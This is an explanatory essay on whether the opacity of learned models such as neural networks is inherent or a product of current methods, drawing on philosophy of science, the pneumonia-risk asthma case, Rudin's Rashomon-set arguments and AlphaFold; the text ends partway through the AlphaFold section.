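# Can scientists understand the machine-learning models they use? Whether opacity is inherent or a result of current methods

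## What it means for a learned model to be opaque

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from data. A programmer writes a general form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the outputs match a collection of examples. Scientists use such models to read medical scans, find objects in telescope images and predict the shapes of proteins. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that their users cannot know or follow the steps or reasons that lead to the outputs. Beisbart (2026) reports in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that even computer scientists struggle to say why an AI application produces a certain output for a given input.

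*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, describes an example from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its detectors register about 600 million collisions a second, and software discards all but 100 of them. Physicists considered using neural networks to do the sorting, since they are faster than the older programs. But nobody could reconstruct why a network had kept one collision and discarded another, and some physicists called the change "a nightmare". If the network discarded evidence of a new particle, that evidence would be lost and nobody would know.

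Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether this opacity is inherent in any model learned from data or results from the way people now train and judge such models. Following the dispute requires a rough idea of what is inside a neural network.

### How a neural network works

In a neural network, a neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and its outputs become the inputs to the next layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, but anyone who has the model file can inspect them.

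The following complete network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden neurons both add up the inputs, with every weight set to 1. The first has a bias of 0, so it outputs the number of ones. The second has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and zero otherwise. The output neuron takes the first neuron's value and subtracts twice the second's. For the inputs 1 and 0 that gives 1 − 0 = 1, and for 1 and 1 it gives 2 − 2 = 0. One sentence explains all nine of the network's adjustable numbers (six weights and three biases, including a bias of zero on the output neuron): count the ones, and cancel the count if there are two. The whole network is a single circuit, which is what researchers call a set of neurons and connections that together carry out one identifiable job.

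A person could choose those nine numbers by hand. For larger networks people leave the choice to training. The weights start at random values, the network makes predictions, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Take a model with one weight, *w*, that predicts *y* = *w* × *x*, and one training example in which *x* is 2 and *y* is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the prediction is 2, the error is 4, and the squared error, which serves as the loss, is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the loss at that point, −16, so raising *w* will lower the loss. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step against its slope:

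new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.05, *w* goes from 1 to 1.8 and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step brings *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps move *w* towards 3, where the loss is zero. Training a large network repeats the same procedure, but each step updates all the weights at once, using a small random batch of examples.

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Attention layers mix information from other tokens into each list, in proportions the network computes from the tokens, and ordinary layers of neurons process each list further. The model then assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the token that actually came next.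 Such models can have hundreds of billions of weights.

All of those weights are open to inspection. With the file and enough time, a scientist could print every multiplication that led from an input to an output. Creel notes that in a smaller image classifier, one can trace each neuron's response to a new picture and work out the final label, yet still not know why the network got the picture right or how much each neuron contributed. Asking a chatbot to explain its output does not solve this problem either. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) points out that a running instance of a language model has no clear access to its own internal workings.

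### What exactly is missing

Many later writers start from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's 2016 account, in which she separates three sources of opacity. A company may keep its model secret, a user may lack the skill to read code, and the scale at which a learned model operates, optimising over huge numbers of dimensions, may not fit the way people reason. In principle, disclosure can end the secrecy and teaching can supply the skill. The dispute is about scale, the only one of the three that is still a problem for an expert who has the whole model on her own computer.

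The standard definition of opacity comes from work on computer simulation that predates the current wave of AI. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process" at that time. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. He argues that most simulations are opaque in this sense because they involve too many computations, performed too fast, for any human or group of humans to reproduce. Because the definition is relative to a knower, a process that is opaque to humans may not be opaque to another kind of agent. Boge and Paul Grünke add a further level, calling a process fundamentally opaque if no agent of any kind could know its relevant elements.

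Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds a dilemma in deciding what counts as a relevant element. If the elements are large chunks of the computation, scientists can know them well enough because there are few of them, but if they are single additions, there are far too many to know and it is doubtful that each one matters. He also doubts that knowing the elements would be enough. He imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. Susan may still fail to see which earlier step was the reason for a later one and be unable to say what would have happened had something been different.

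Beisbart's example is a climate model that predicts a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. A scientist can know, in a thin sense, why the model gives that figure: the program started from certain conditions and solved certain equations correctly. But if she were asked how the figure would change under a different treatment of clouds, she would probably have to run the model again. Beisbart therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. This seems to me better than a bare list of unknown steps, because it explains why a complete printout of a network would give us so little understanding.

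Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. A system can lack any one of these and still have the others. Cosmologists lacked structural transparency when they used two standard software packages without knowing that they contained integration errors, which a team found only by comparing the packages' results. Run transparency can fail when cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its data. Reading the code will not reveal this corruption. A trained neural network typically lacks functional transparency, because its engineers know the learning algorithm but cannot state the procedure it produced.

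The computer scientist Anders Søgaard draws another distinction. A network is inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why it generally gives the outputs it does, and training-opaque if they cannot say how its weights resulted from its training data. To find which features of neural networks are enough to cause each kind of opacity, he takes a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions), adds one suspect feature, and checks whether the model becomes opaque.

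Most of the suspected causes of opacity don't by themselves make a model hard to understand. Neurons respond nonlinearly, but so do simple tax systems in which a rate applies only above a threshold, and people understand those. Networks use continuous numbers, but so do many models that people find easy. Hidden neurons have no meaning fixed in advance, but science uses many intermediate quantities, and a small model with a few of them is still readable. However, a decision tree with a million nested questions is as hard to understand as a network, so Søgaard concludes that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. Training-opacity comes from incremental learning, in which the result depends on the order of the examples. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque in this sense, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order.

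Size alone does not make a model opaque. A network with a million identical weights would be large but easy to describe. A large model is opaque when nobody knows how to summarise it, and Søgaard's own remedy is a shorter summary, which he expects to lose accuracy as it gets shorter. One common way to get such a summary is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Creel discusses LIME, which probes a model with inputs close to one case and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. Applied to a diagnostic network, LIME might show a doctor which symptoms counted most towards a diagnosis of flu. The network itself used hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and contained no such reasons in readable form. An interpretable model avoids this gap between the explanation and the model, because people can read the model's own working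 parts.

### Intelligibility

Scientists usually want to be able to use a theory, not to have every detail of it in view. *A contextual approach to scientific understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2005) bases its account of understanding on that ability. De Regt later restated the criterion in a book. As worded in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory T is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can "recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations".

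The criterion applies fairly easily to models. A small linear model might predict crop yield as 3 + 0.8 × rainfall − 1.5 × soil salinity, in suitable units. An agronomist can see at once that salt hurts the crop, that rain helps, and that one more unit of salt cancels nearly two units of rain, even in fields she has never visited. If she were given an image classifier with a hundred million weights, she might guess that blurring a picture would hurt its accuracy. But even after reading the weights, she would not guess that a change too slight for the eye to notice can make the classifier misidentify the picture completely. Researchers have found many such changes.

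The criterion is only a sufficient condition, so a model that fails it could be intelligible in some other way. It also depends on context. De Regt and Dieks hold that which theories meet it can change over time. A network whose behavior nobody can anticipate today might become intelligible to people with better concepts and more practice, even if its weights stay the same. The critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that just-so stories seem able to satisfy de Regt's conditions for understanding. An explanation of a network can likewise be easy to use but wrong, so there must also be evidence that it fits the network.

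### Two claims about where opacity comes from

The inherent claim is that any learned model good enough for a hard task will be opaque to its users, whatever the training method. The contingent claim is that there are equally good models that people can understand, and that other methods can find them with an acceptable amount of resources. Facchini and Termine describe something close to the inherent claim as the "received view" in technical work on explainable AI, where most researchers implicitly treat opacity as an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems. Crooked Timber calls opacity "a design feature of contemporary LLMs", which fits either claim, since designers may or may not be able to remove a feature.

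The inherent and contingent claims cannot both be true of the same task. They could both be false if an understandable model exists but no practical method will find it. A single understandable model that does a hard task as well as opaque models do would refute the inherent claim as stated, though defenders of the claim could reply that the task was not so hard. The contingent claim has to be supported separately for each task.

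There are at least three arguments that opacity is inherent, and different evidence would undermine each. One is based on the complexity of the task. Søgaard notes that some problems have no solution that relies on only a few variables. A reader might judge a short film review by weighing four favourable words against two unfavourable ones, but as reviews get longer, the words that matter become too many for anyone to hold in mind. If a task cannot be reduced to a few variables, every accurate model of it will be complicated, even one written by hand.

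Another explanation for opacity is that learned models are found by search. An engineer who designs a machine can usually say why each part is there, whereas gradient descent keeps whatever lowers the loss. Genetic programming, another search method that Creel discusses, swaps and mutates pieces of competing programs and keeps the fittest, which are often long and unintuitive. On this view, even a simple task may end up with a baffling solution, because baffling solutions that work are far more common than tidy ones. But programs that people write can also become hard to follow, as climate models do when modellers add many local fixes over the years without theoretical motivation.

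The remaining argument that opacity is inherent rests on the limits of human minds. People can consider only a few things at once, and what Humphreys calls essential opacity comes from limits like this. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in computation does not come from a person's limits, in which case a cleverer scientist would not help. But people can get around their limits by finding a higher level of description. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who said that tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of computer tape with no sign in it of temperature or turbulence. Physicists understand water because they have those concepts. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, concludes that learned models are opaque partly because of the number of unknown steps and partly because researchers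 currently lack informative higher-level descriptions. Much of the dispute is about whether they can find such descriptions.

Defenders of the contingent claim attribute opacity to current practice instead. The usual loss measures only how well a network predicts, so it doesn't favor the simpler of two networks that make the same predictions. Engineers sometimes add a penalty for complexity, but then they have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Fields also rank models by their scores on shared benchmarks, as biologists do with protein-structure predictors such as AlphaFold, and a model that comes second gets little credit for being readable. Hardware contributes too, because the chips that train large networks are fastest at multiplying dense matrices, which are grids of numbers with few zeros. A network in which most connections are zero may be much easier to trace, but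 the chips gain little speed from the zeros, so it can cost more to train to the same performance.

These habits could change, but changing them would not necessarily produce models that are both understandable and as good. The only way to find out is to look at particular tasks and ask three questions about each. Does an understandable model exist that does the job as well as the opaque one? Can a training method find it without a person who already knows the answer? How much accuracy is lost, how much computing is needed, and how many months of expert work does it take to explain the result? The answers can differ in how far they favor the understandable model. It might perform as well as the opaque one and be found by ordinary training, yet need a hundred times the computing. The claim that opacity is a result of current methods would then depend on how much computing a laboratory was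 prepared to pay for.

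## Pneumonia risk: a readable model that matched the opaque ones

Doctors want to know which pneumonia patients are likely to die, so that they can admit them to hospital and treat the others at home. Researchers have published a model for this task that people can read and that predicts about as well as opaque models. About twenty years before, an earlier team had rejected a neural network because nobody could tell what it had learned.

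### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s a group from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University set out to lower the cost of treating pneumonia. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) wanted a model that relied on a few key findings and that a doctor could work through on paper. The group had the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of them died. From more than 250 items in the records, clinical experts picked 46 variables, including age, temperature, blood chemistry, other diseases and chest X-ray findings.

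Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The neural network had eight hidden neurons and about 600 weights. Logistic regression, the standard method in medicine, multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A rule learner produced lists of if-then statements, such as "if systolic blood pressure is under 60, then the patient is at high risk."

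To compare the models, the researchers used each one to pick the patients most likely to survive, then measured its error rate as the share of those patients who died. Whether they picked 10% of the patients or 60%, the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that telling logistic regression's error rate apart from that of any other model would take at least 27,000 test patients, and usually far more.

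Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, later reported with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule learner had learned a rule that patients with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that predicted low risk for asthmatics would recommend sending them home, where they would not get that treatment.

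A test set could not expose this mistake, because the test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. A model with the asthma rule would score better than one without it. Cooper and colleagues had explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home, an assumption that fails here. They noted that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, and that such a trial would be unethical.

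The group decided against using the neural network on patients. Nobody had found the asthma rule inside it, but they assumed it had learned the same pattern because it was trained on the same records. They knew how to fix that fault, for example by retraining the network without asthmatics, but they worried about similar faults that nobody had thought of. If pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, for instance, the network would recommend sending them home too. The group chose logistic regression instead, in which they could correct the asthma rule by changing one weight.

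The project's papers from 1995 and 1997 list asthma as a variable but don't mention the rule, so this history depends on an account a participant gave two decades later. But the pattern is not in doubt, because Caruana and colleagues found it again in the same data.

The amount of accuracy the group gave up is less clear than people usually suggest. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues report that the neural network scored 0.86 on one of the project's two datasets, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

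These figures match a smaller dataset, which *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used to predict death, severe complications or emergency intensive care. The best model averaged ten networks with about 15,000 weights each and scored 0.863. The rule learner scored 0.851, and a simple Bayesian model that treats each finding as independent evidence scored 0.854. With 686 test patients, neither was significantly worse than the networks. Logistic regression scored 0.829 with half the training data but only 0.774 with all of it, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables. Most of the well-known gap between the networks and logistic regression therefore seems to come from one badly fitted regression.

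### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients in 2015 with a generalized additive model. Such a model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the values:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆)

Here *p* is the probability of death, *b* is a baseline, and each *f* is a curve that turns one variable, such as age, into a risk score. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, so *p* stays between 0 and 1 whatever the scores add up to. Plain logistic regression requires every *f* to be a straight line, but an additive model lets each one take any shape, and a doctor can look at it as a graph.

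Some variables matter only in combination, so the researchers also allowed terms of the form *f*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), each of which a doctor can view as a coloured map. The 46 variables form 1,035 possible pairs. The procedure first fitted the best model without pairs, then ranked the pairs by how much of the remaining error each accounted for. It kept ten, giving a model of 56 terms.

The researchers fitted the curves with boosting. The program fits a very small decision tree to the data, fits the next tree to the errors that remain, and repeats this many times. If each tree uses only one variable, all the trees that use age add up to a single age curve. Microsoft later released software for such models under the name explainable boosting machine.

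The paper gives these AUC scores for the pneumonia data and for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving:

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

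On pneumonia, the readable models scored higher than two opaque ones, a random forest and boosted trees, both of which combine many decision trees. The table doesn't include a neural network, but elsewhere in the paper Caruana and colleagues report that the old network beat logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02. That would put the network at roughly 0.86, so the additive model either matched it or did slightly worse.

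Anyone can score a patient by hand with the published model. For an invented patient aged 86 with a temperature of 41.6 °C, the age curve adds 0.35 and the fever adds at least a full point. This example assumes that every other term is zero, which means average risk. The baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a death rate of 10%.

−2.197 + 0.35 + 1.00 = −0.847

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^0.847) = 0.30

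The model gives this patient a 30% chance of dying. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the age score would be −0.27 and the risk 19%. Suppose the 86-year-old also has asthma, and the asthma term is −0.30 (an invented figure). The total falls to −1.147 and the risk to 24%. A doctor who sees the negative term can set it to zero, which returns the risk to 30%, or to +0.30, which raises the risk to 37%. The right value has to come from medical knowledge, because these hospital records don't include outcomes for asthmatics who stay at home.

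The graphs revealed other problems. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason as asthma, and the researchers of the 1990s had missed both effects. The heart-rate curve was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. No patient had a recorded rate in that range, because the database stored every normal rate as zero.

The curves also account for most of the additive model's gain in accuracy over logistic regression. For the logistic regression, medical experts had divided continuous measurements into bands, such as ages 55 to 63. When Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01, which is most of that gain. The more accurate model was therefore also more informative to read, because it showed how risk changes within a band.

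A readable model can still mislead a reader who takes it for a description of causes. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves would change if someone added or removed a correlated variable. The researchers also can't tell whether a small jump in risk at age 67 reflects retirement, a change of health insurance or chance.

The readmission model is harder to call readable because it has more than 4,000 terms. For a single patient, the software can sort the terms by how much each contributed to the prediction, and usually fewer than 100 matter. For example, 19 admissions in the past year explain much of one patient's high predicted risk. But no doctor will look through 4,000 graphs for another asthma rule, and being able to do so was the reason for preferring a readable model.

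### Breiman's two cultures

The result went against a view that the statistician Leo Breiman had made influential. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) divided statisticians into two cultures. Those in the first assume that data come from a known type of formula, such as a weighted sum plus random error, and estimate its coefficients. Those in the second treat the process that produces the data as unknown and judge a model only by how well it predicts new cases. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians were in the first culture, and thought that many of their published conclusions were worthless because they had never checked whether the formula fitted.

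Breiman sided with the second culture and accepted that this meant giving up interpretability. He wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." His main evidence compared single decision trees with random forests, a method he had developed that combines the votes of many different trees. A single tree got 12.4% wrong on a letter-recognition task and a forest 3.4%, while on breast cancer data the figures were 5.9% and 2.9%. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He advised getting accuracy first and trying to understand the model afterwards.

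The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks Breiman compared forests with the wrong simple models. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that his single trees came from a program called CART, which picks the best-looking question at each step and never searches for the best tree as a whole. A good small tree may therefore exist even when CART produces a poor one. Programs can now find accurate small trees within minutes, even for large datasets, which wasn't possible when Breiman and his co-authors published CART in 1984. His other simple models were mostly linear, and a straight line cannot represent a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs.

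Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, raised a version of this objection in his reply to Breiman's 2001 paper. He had tried to improve a readable scorecard by adding complexity, but nothing raised its performance on test data. A colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights did slightly worse than the scorecard. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception. Rudin believes it is the norm for data of this kind, and the pneumonia results support her view.

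### Why a simple model is often there to find

Rudin's explanation uses an observation from Breiman's own paper, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. With 30 variables there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear formula, and many of these formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Each gives a different picture of which variables matter.

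Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as

*R*(*F*, *θ*) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + *θ* }

*F* is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. *L*(*f*) is the loss of model *f* on the training data, *f*\* is the model in the class with the lowest loss, and *θ* is how much worse a model may be and still count as good. If the best tree gets 15% of cases wrong and *θ* is 0.01, the set contains every tree that gets at most 16% wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that is in the set.

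A large Rashomon set makes a simple accurate model likely because simple functions can approximate complicated ones, and a looser approximation can use a simpler function. The age curve in the pneumonia model rises from −0.27 to +0.35. If any curve within 0.05 of it predicted equally well, a staircase with steps 0.1 high could stay close enough to a steadily rising curve with only seven levels. If the tolerance were only 0.005, the staircase would need 62 levels.

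The argument requires the set to contain a solid region of neighbouring models, and the simple class to contain a close approximation to every model in the complicated class. Even then, it shows only that a simple model exists. Finding the best small tree or scorecard can be computationally very hard. But Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest a way to tell, with little computation, whether the search is worth starting. If several standard methods all perform about equally well, as the eight pneumonia models of 1997 did, the Rashomon set is probably large.

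Large Rashomon sets often come from noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes that the inputs cannot account for. Two patients with identical records may have different fates. A small calculation shows part of the effect. Suppose that model A gets 10% of cases wrong and model B gets 15% wrong, and that someone then flips 20% of the yes-or-no outcomes at random. A model with error rate *e* now has the error rate

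*e* × 0.8 + (1 − *e*) × 0.2

which is 26% for A and 29% for B. The gap between them has shrunk from five points to three. With a tolerance of four points, B was outside the Rashomon set before the flips and is inside it afterwards.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer route that includes the analyst's choices. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from sample to sample. In the example, the variance of model A's loss on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Complicated models then do well on the training data and worse on new data. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. A larger fraction of the models in the simpler class are nearly as good as the best one, so an even simpler model is likely to be good enough. The researchers observed this last step in 19 datasets and proved it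 for decision trees under certain assumptions.

Breiman's own results fit this account fairly well. On a diabetes dataset, a single tree got 25.3% of cases wrong and the forest got 24.2% wrong, so the added complexity barely improved accuracy. The large improvements mostly came on tasks with low error rates, such as recognising letters. One exception was a set of 214 glass samples, on which the forest cut the error rate from 30.4% to 22.0%. High error rates can also have causes other than noise, such as too few examples.

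Noise can produce large Rashomon sets. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), by Rudin and colleagues, adds that they also arise when the classes are far apart, since many different boundaries then fit between them.

Rudin has since become more confident. In the interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (Scallan, 2026), she says black boxes have a "mystique" that makes people assume they are more accurate. She says the data for loan decisions, criminal risk and many healthcare problems are too noisy to support so much complexity, and that her group's proofs cover very general conditions. She also recalls a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, using cable records going back to the 1880s. Her first black-box model recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the power engineers could read them and point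 out errors in the data, and accuracy rose above anything the black boxes had achieved. Comparing finished models on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit.

Rudin reported in 2025 that, for tables of noisy data, sparse additive models and small optimised trees are enough for most problems, and well-optimised scorecards match black boxes in many applications. Newer credit data from FICO (formerly Fair Isaac) gave the same result as Hoadley's. Most of the studies she cites as evidence come from her own group, though Hoadley's scorecard and the 2015 pneumonia study don't. The theory also doesn't guarantee that a readable model will match a black box on any particular table, so a scientist still has to train both and compare them.

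### Explaining a black box afterwards

Many engineers now train an opaque model and then add a post-hoc explanation, which is close to Breiman's advice to get accuracy first and understanding later. Rudin rejected this approach in a 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. Her basic objection is that an explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, since otherwise it could replace the model. If a short list of rules agreed with a neural network on 95% of the 4,352 pneumonia test patients, it would disagree on about 218 of them, and these might well be the unusual patients for whom a doctor most wants an explanation.

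The nine-number network described earlier, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, shows how misleading a simple approximation can be. The straight-line formula that best fits its four outputs is a constant 0.5, with a weight of zero on both inputs. Someone who took this for an explanation would conclude that neither input matters, although the output depends entirely on them. A method such as LIME, which fits a formula only to inputs near one case, avoids that mistake, but an explanation that is accurate for one case can be wrong about another. Near the case where both inputs are 1, it would show each input lowering the output, and near the case where both are 0, it would show each raising it.

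A simple post-hoc test might have caught the asthma problem in the 1990s. The researchers could have changed "no asthma" to "asthma" in every record and checked whether the network's predicted risk fell. Repeating this for all 46 variables, and even for all 1,035 pairs, is easy on a modern computer. But a network can also contain patterns that involve three or more variables, and there are too many combinations to test them all. The additive model's formula has no terms for such patterns, so a doctor who has read all 56 graphs has seen everything that affects the prediction.

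Caruana (2017) gave an audience a harder version of the choice, in which a hospital has a model trained on a million patients that scores an AUC of 0.95 on test data. Caruana argued that the model is still not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. For pneumonia, meeting that requirement sacrificed almost no accuracy. The requirement would be more controversial for a task on which the readable model was clearly worse, because more patients would then get wrong predictions.

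### Images, sound and text

The pneumonia model could be readable because its inputs were already understandable to people. Seven of the 46 variables are chest X-ray findings, such as whether there is fluid around the lungs. A person had looked at the X-ray and recorded these findings before training began, so the model did not have to interpret the image.

An additive model of the raw X-ray would have one curve for each pixel. A doctor could learn nothing from the curve for a single pixel, because the same pixel shows a rib in one patient and lung in another. Sound has the same problem, since a recording is a long series of air-pressure readings, and so does text, where the effect of a word depends on the words around it. In Breiman's data on 256-pixel images of handwritten digits, for example, a single tree got 17.1% wrong, a forest 6.2%, and a neural network designed for the task 5.1%.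 A better search might find a more accurate tree, but it would still classify images by the darkness of single pixels.

Rudin grants much of this. Her 2025 paper separates noisy problems from those in which the input determines the answer. A photograph of a chair, for example, always has the same correct label. She puts vision and language in this second group and accepts that very large neural networks dominate both, but she claims that these networks have not made, and cannot make, much difference to noisy problems. The theory therefore explains why a simple model was available for pneumonia and why nobody should expect one for photographs.

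Her distinction is about noise in the answers, though, while the difficulty with pixels is about the meaning of the inputs, and a problem can have both noisy answers and pixel inputs. Predicting from a raw scan whether a patient will develop cancer within five years is noisy because chance affects who falls ill. Under the Rashomon argument, many models should do about equally well, and some should be mathematically simple. But a simple function of pixels may still mean nothing to a radiologist. A readable model first needs the pixels turned into quantities such as the size and shape of a growth. A person can do this by hand, or a network can learn to do it, for instance with a concept bottleneck, a layer that makes the prediction pass through named concepts. If a network does it, that step may be as opaque as the model it was meant to replace.

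Breiman described noise as the effect of unmeasured variables, so the amount of noise also depends on what people choose to measure. If hospitals recorded each patient's full scan, genome and minute-by-minute heart rate, some of the apparent chance in who dies of pneumonia would become predictable. A complicated model might then predict deaths better than the 56 graphs do. The 2015 result shows only that an understandable model was as good as the opaque ones for 46 variables that doctors had chosen.

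## AlphaFold: a tool biologists trust without understanding it

Biologists who want to predict the shape of a protein have no ready-made list of meaningful variables like the one the pneumonia researchers used. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which its function depends on. Reading the order of the amino acids is now routine, but determining a single shape by experiment can take months or years. After decades of this work, experimentally determined structures covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

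AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the company DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence. In 2020 DeepMind entered it in CASP14, a blind test in which teams predict structures that experimenters have worked out but not yet released. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms over the best-fitting 95% of each protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Two of the developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

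### What goes in and what comes out

AlphaFold takes in a protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins lined up beneath it, and the known structures of a few relatives if there are any. The alignment matters because residues that touch tend to evolve together. Suppose residue 20 has a positive charge and touches residue 75, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes residue 20 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working, unless residue 75 becomes positive. If positions 20 and 75 keep changing together across many species, they probably touch. AlphaFold's accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences.

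The output is a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen, plus a confidence score for each residue. The score, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100 and is AlphaFold's prediction of how well the distances around that residue will match the experimental structure. Jumper and colleagues checked it on 10,795 protein chains that were newer than the training data, and the best-fitting line was

accuracy = 0.997 × pLDDT − 1.17

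A chain with a score of 90 therefore had an accuracy of about 89 on average. The correlation was 0.76, so the score accounts for about 58% of the variation in accuracy between chains. The score is a useful guide, but some high-scoring predictions will still be wrong.

### Geometry built in by hand

DeepMind's engineers built a good deal of theory into the network. Its main part, the trunk, has 48 blocks, and each block updates a table with an entry for every pair of residues. The entries have to be consistent with a single shape. If residues A and B are 5 ångströms apart and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. The engineers therefore made each block update the entry for A and C using the entries for the other two pairs. After the trunk, a structure module places the residues in space, using a calculation that gives the same result however the whole protein is turned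 or moved.

This theory restricts how the network computes, but scientists can't infer from it what the learned numbers mean. The triangle rule fixes which entries the network combines, while training determines what each entry stands for and how much weight it gets. Unlike the pneumonia model's inputs, AlphaFold's pair entries are long lists of unnamed, learned numbers. AlphaFold forms hydrogen bonds correctly although nobody gave it a score for them, so a chemist will find no hydrogen-bond term to inspect. The structure module also lets the chain break while it moves the residues, so the intermediate shapes are not stages that a real protein passes through.

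Jumper and colleagues tried to follow the computation by training a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks in AlphaFold's trunk. The trunk runs four times, so this gave them 192 intermediate structures per protein. For one bacterial protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks, but for a difficult coronavirus protein, the network kept rearranging the pieces through nearly its whole depth. These sequences show when AlphaFold arrives at a structure, but not why it produces that structure rather than another.

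### Signs of learned physics

A protein generally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy. In principle, anyone with an accurate formula for that energy could predict the shape by searching for the minimum, but accurate formulas are hard to write and there are far too many possible shapes to check each one. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) proposed that AlphaFold has learned something like an energy function and uses the alignment only to find the right region to search.

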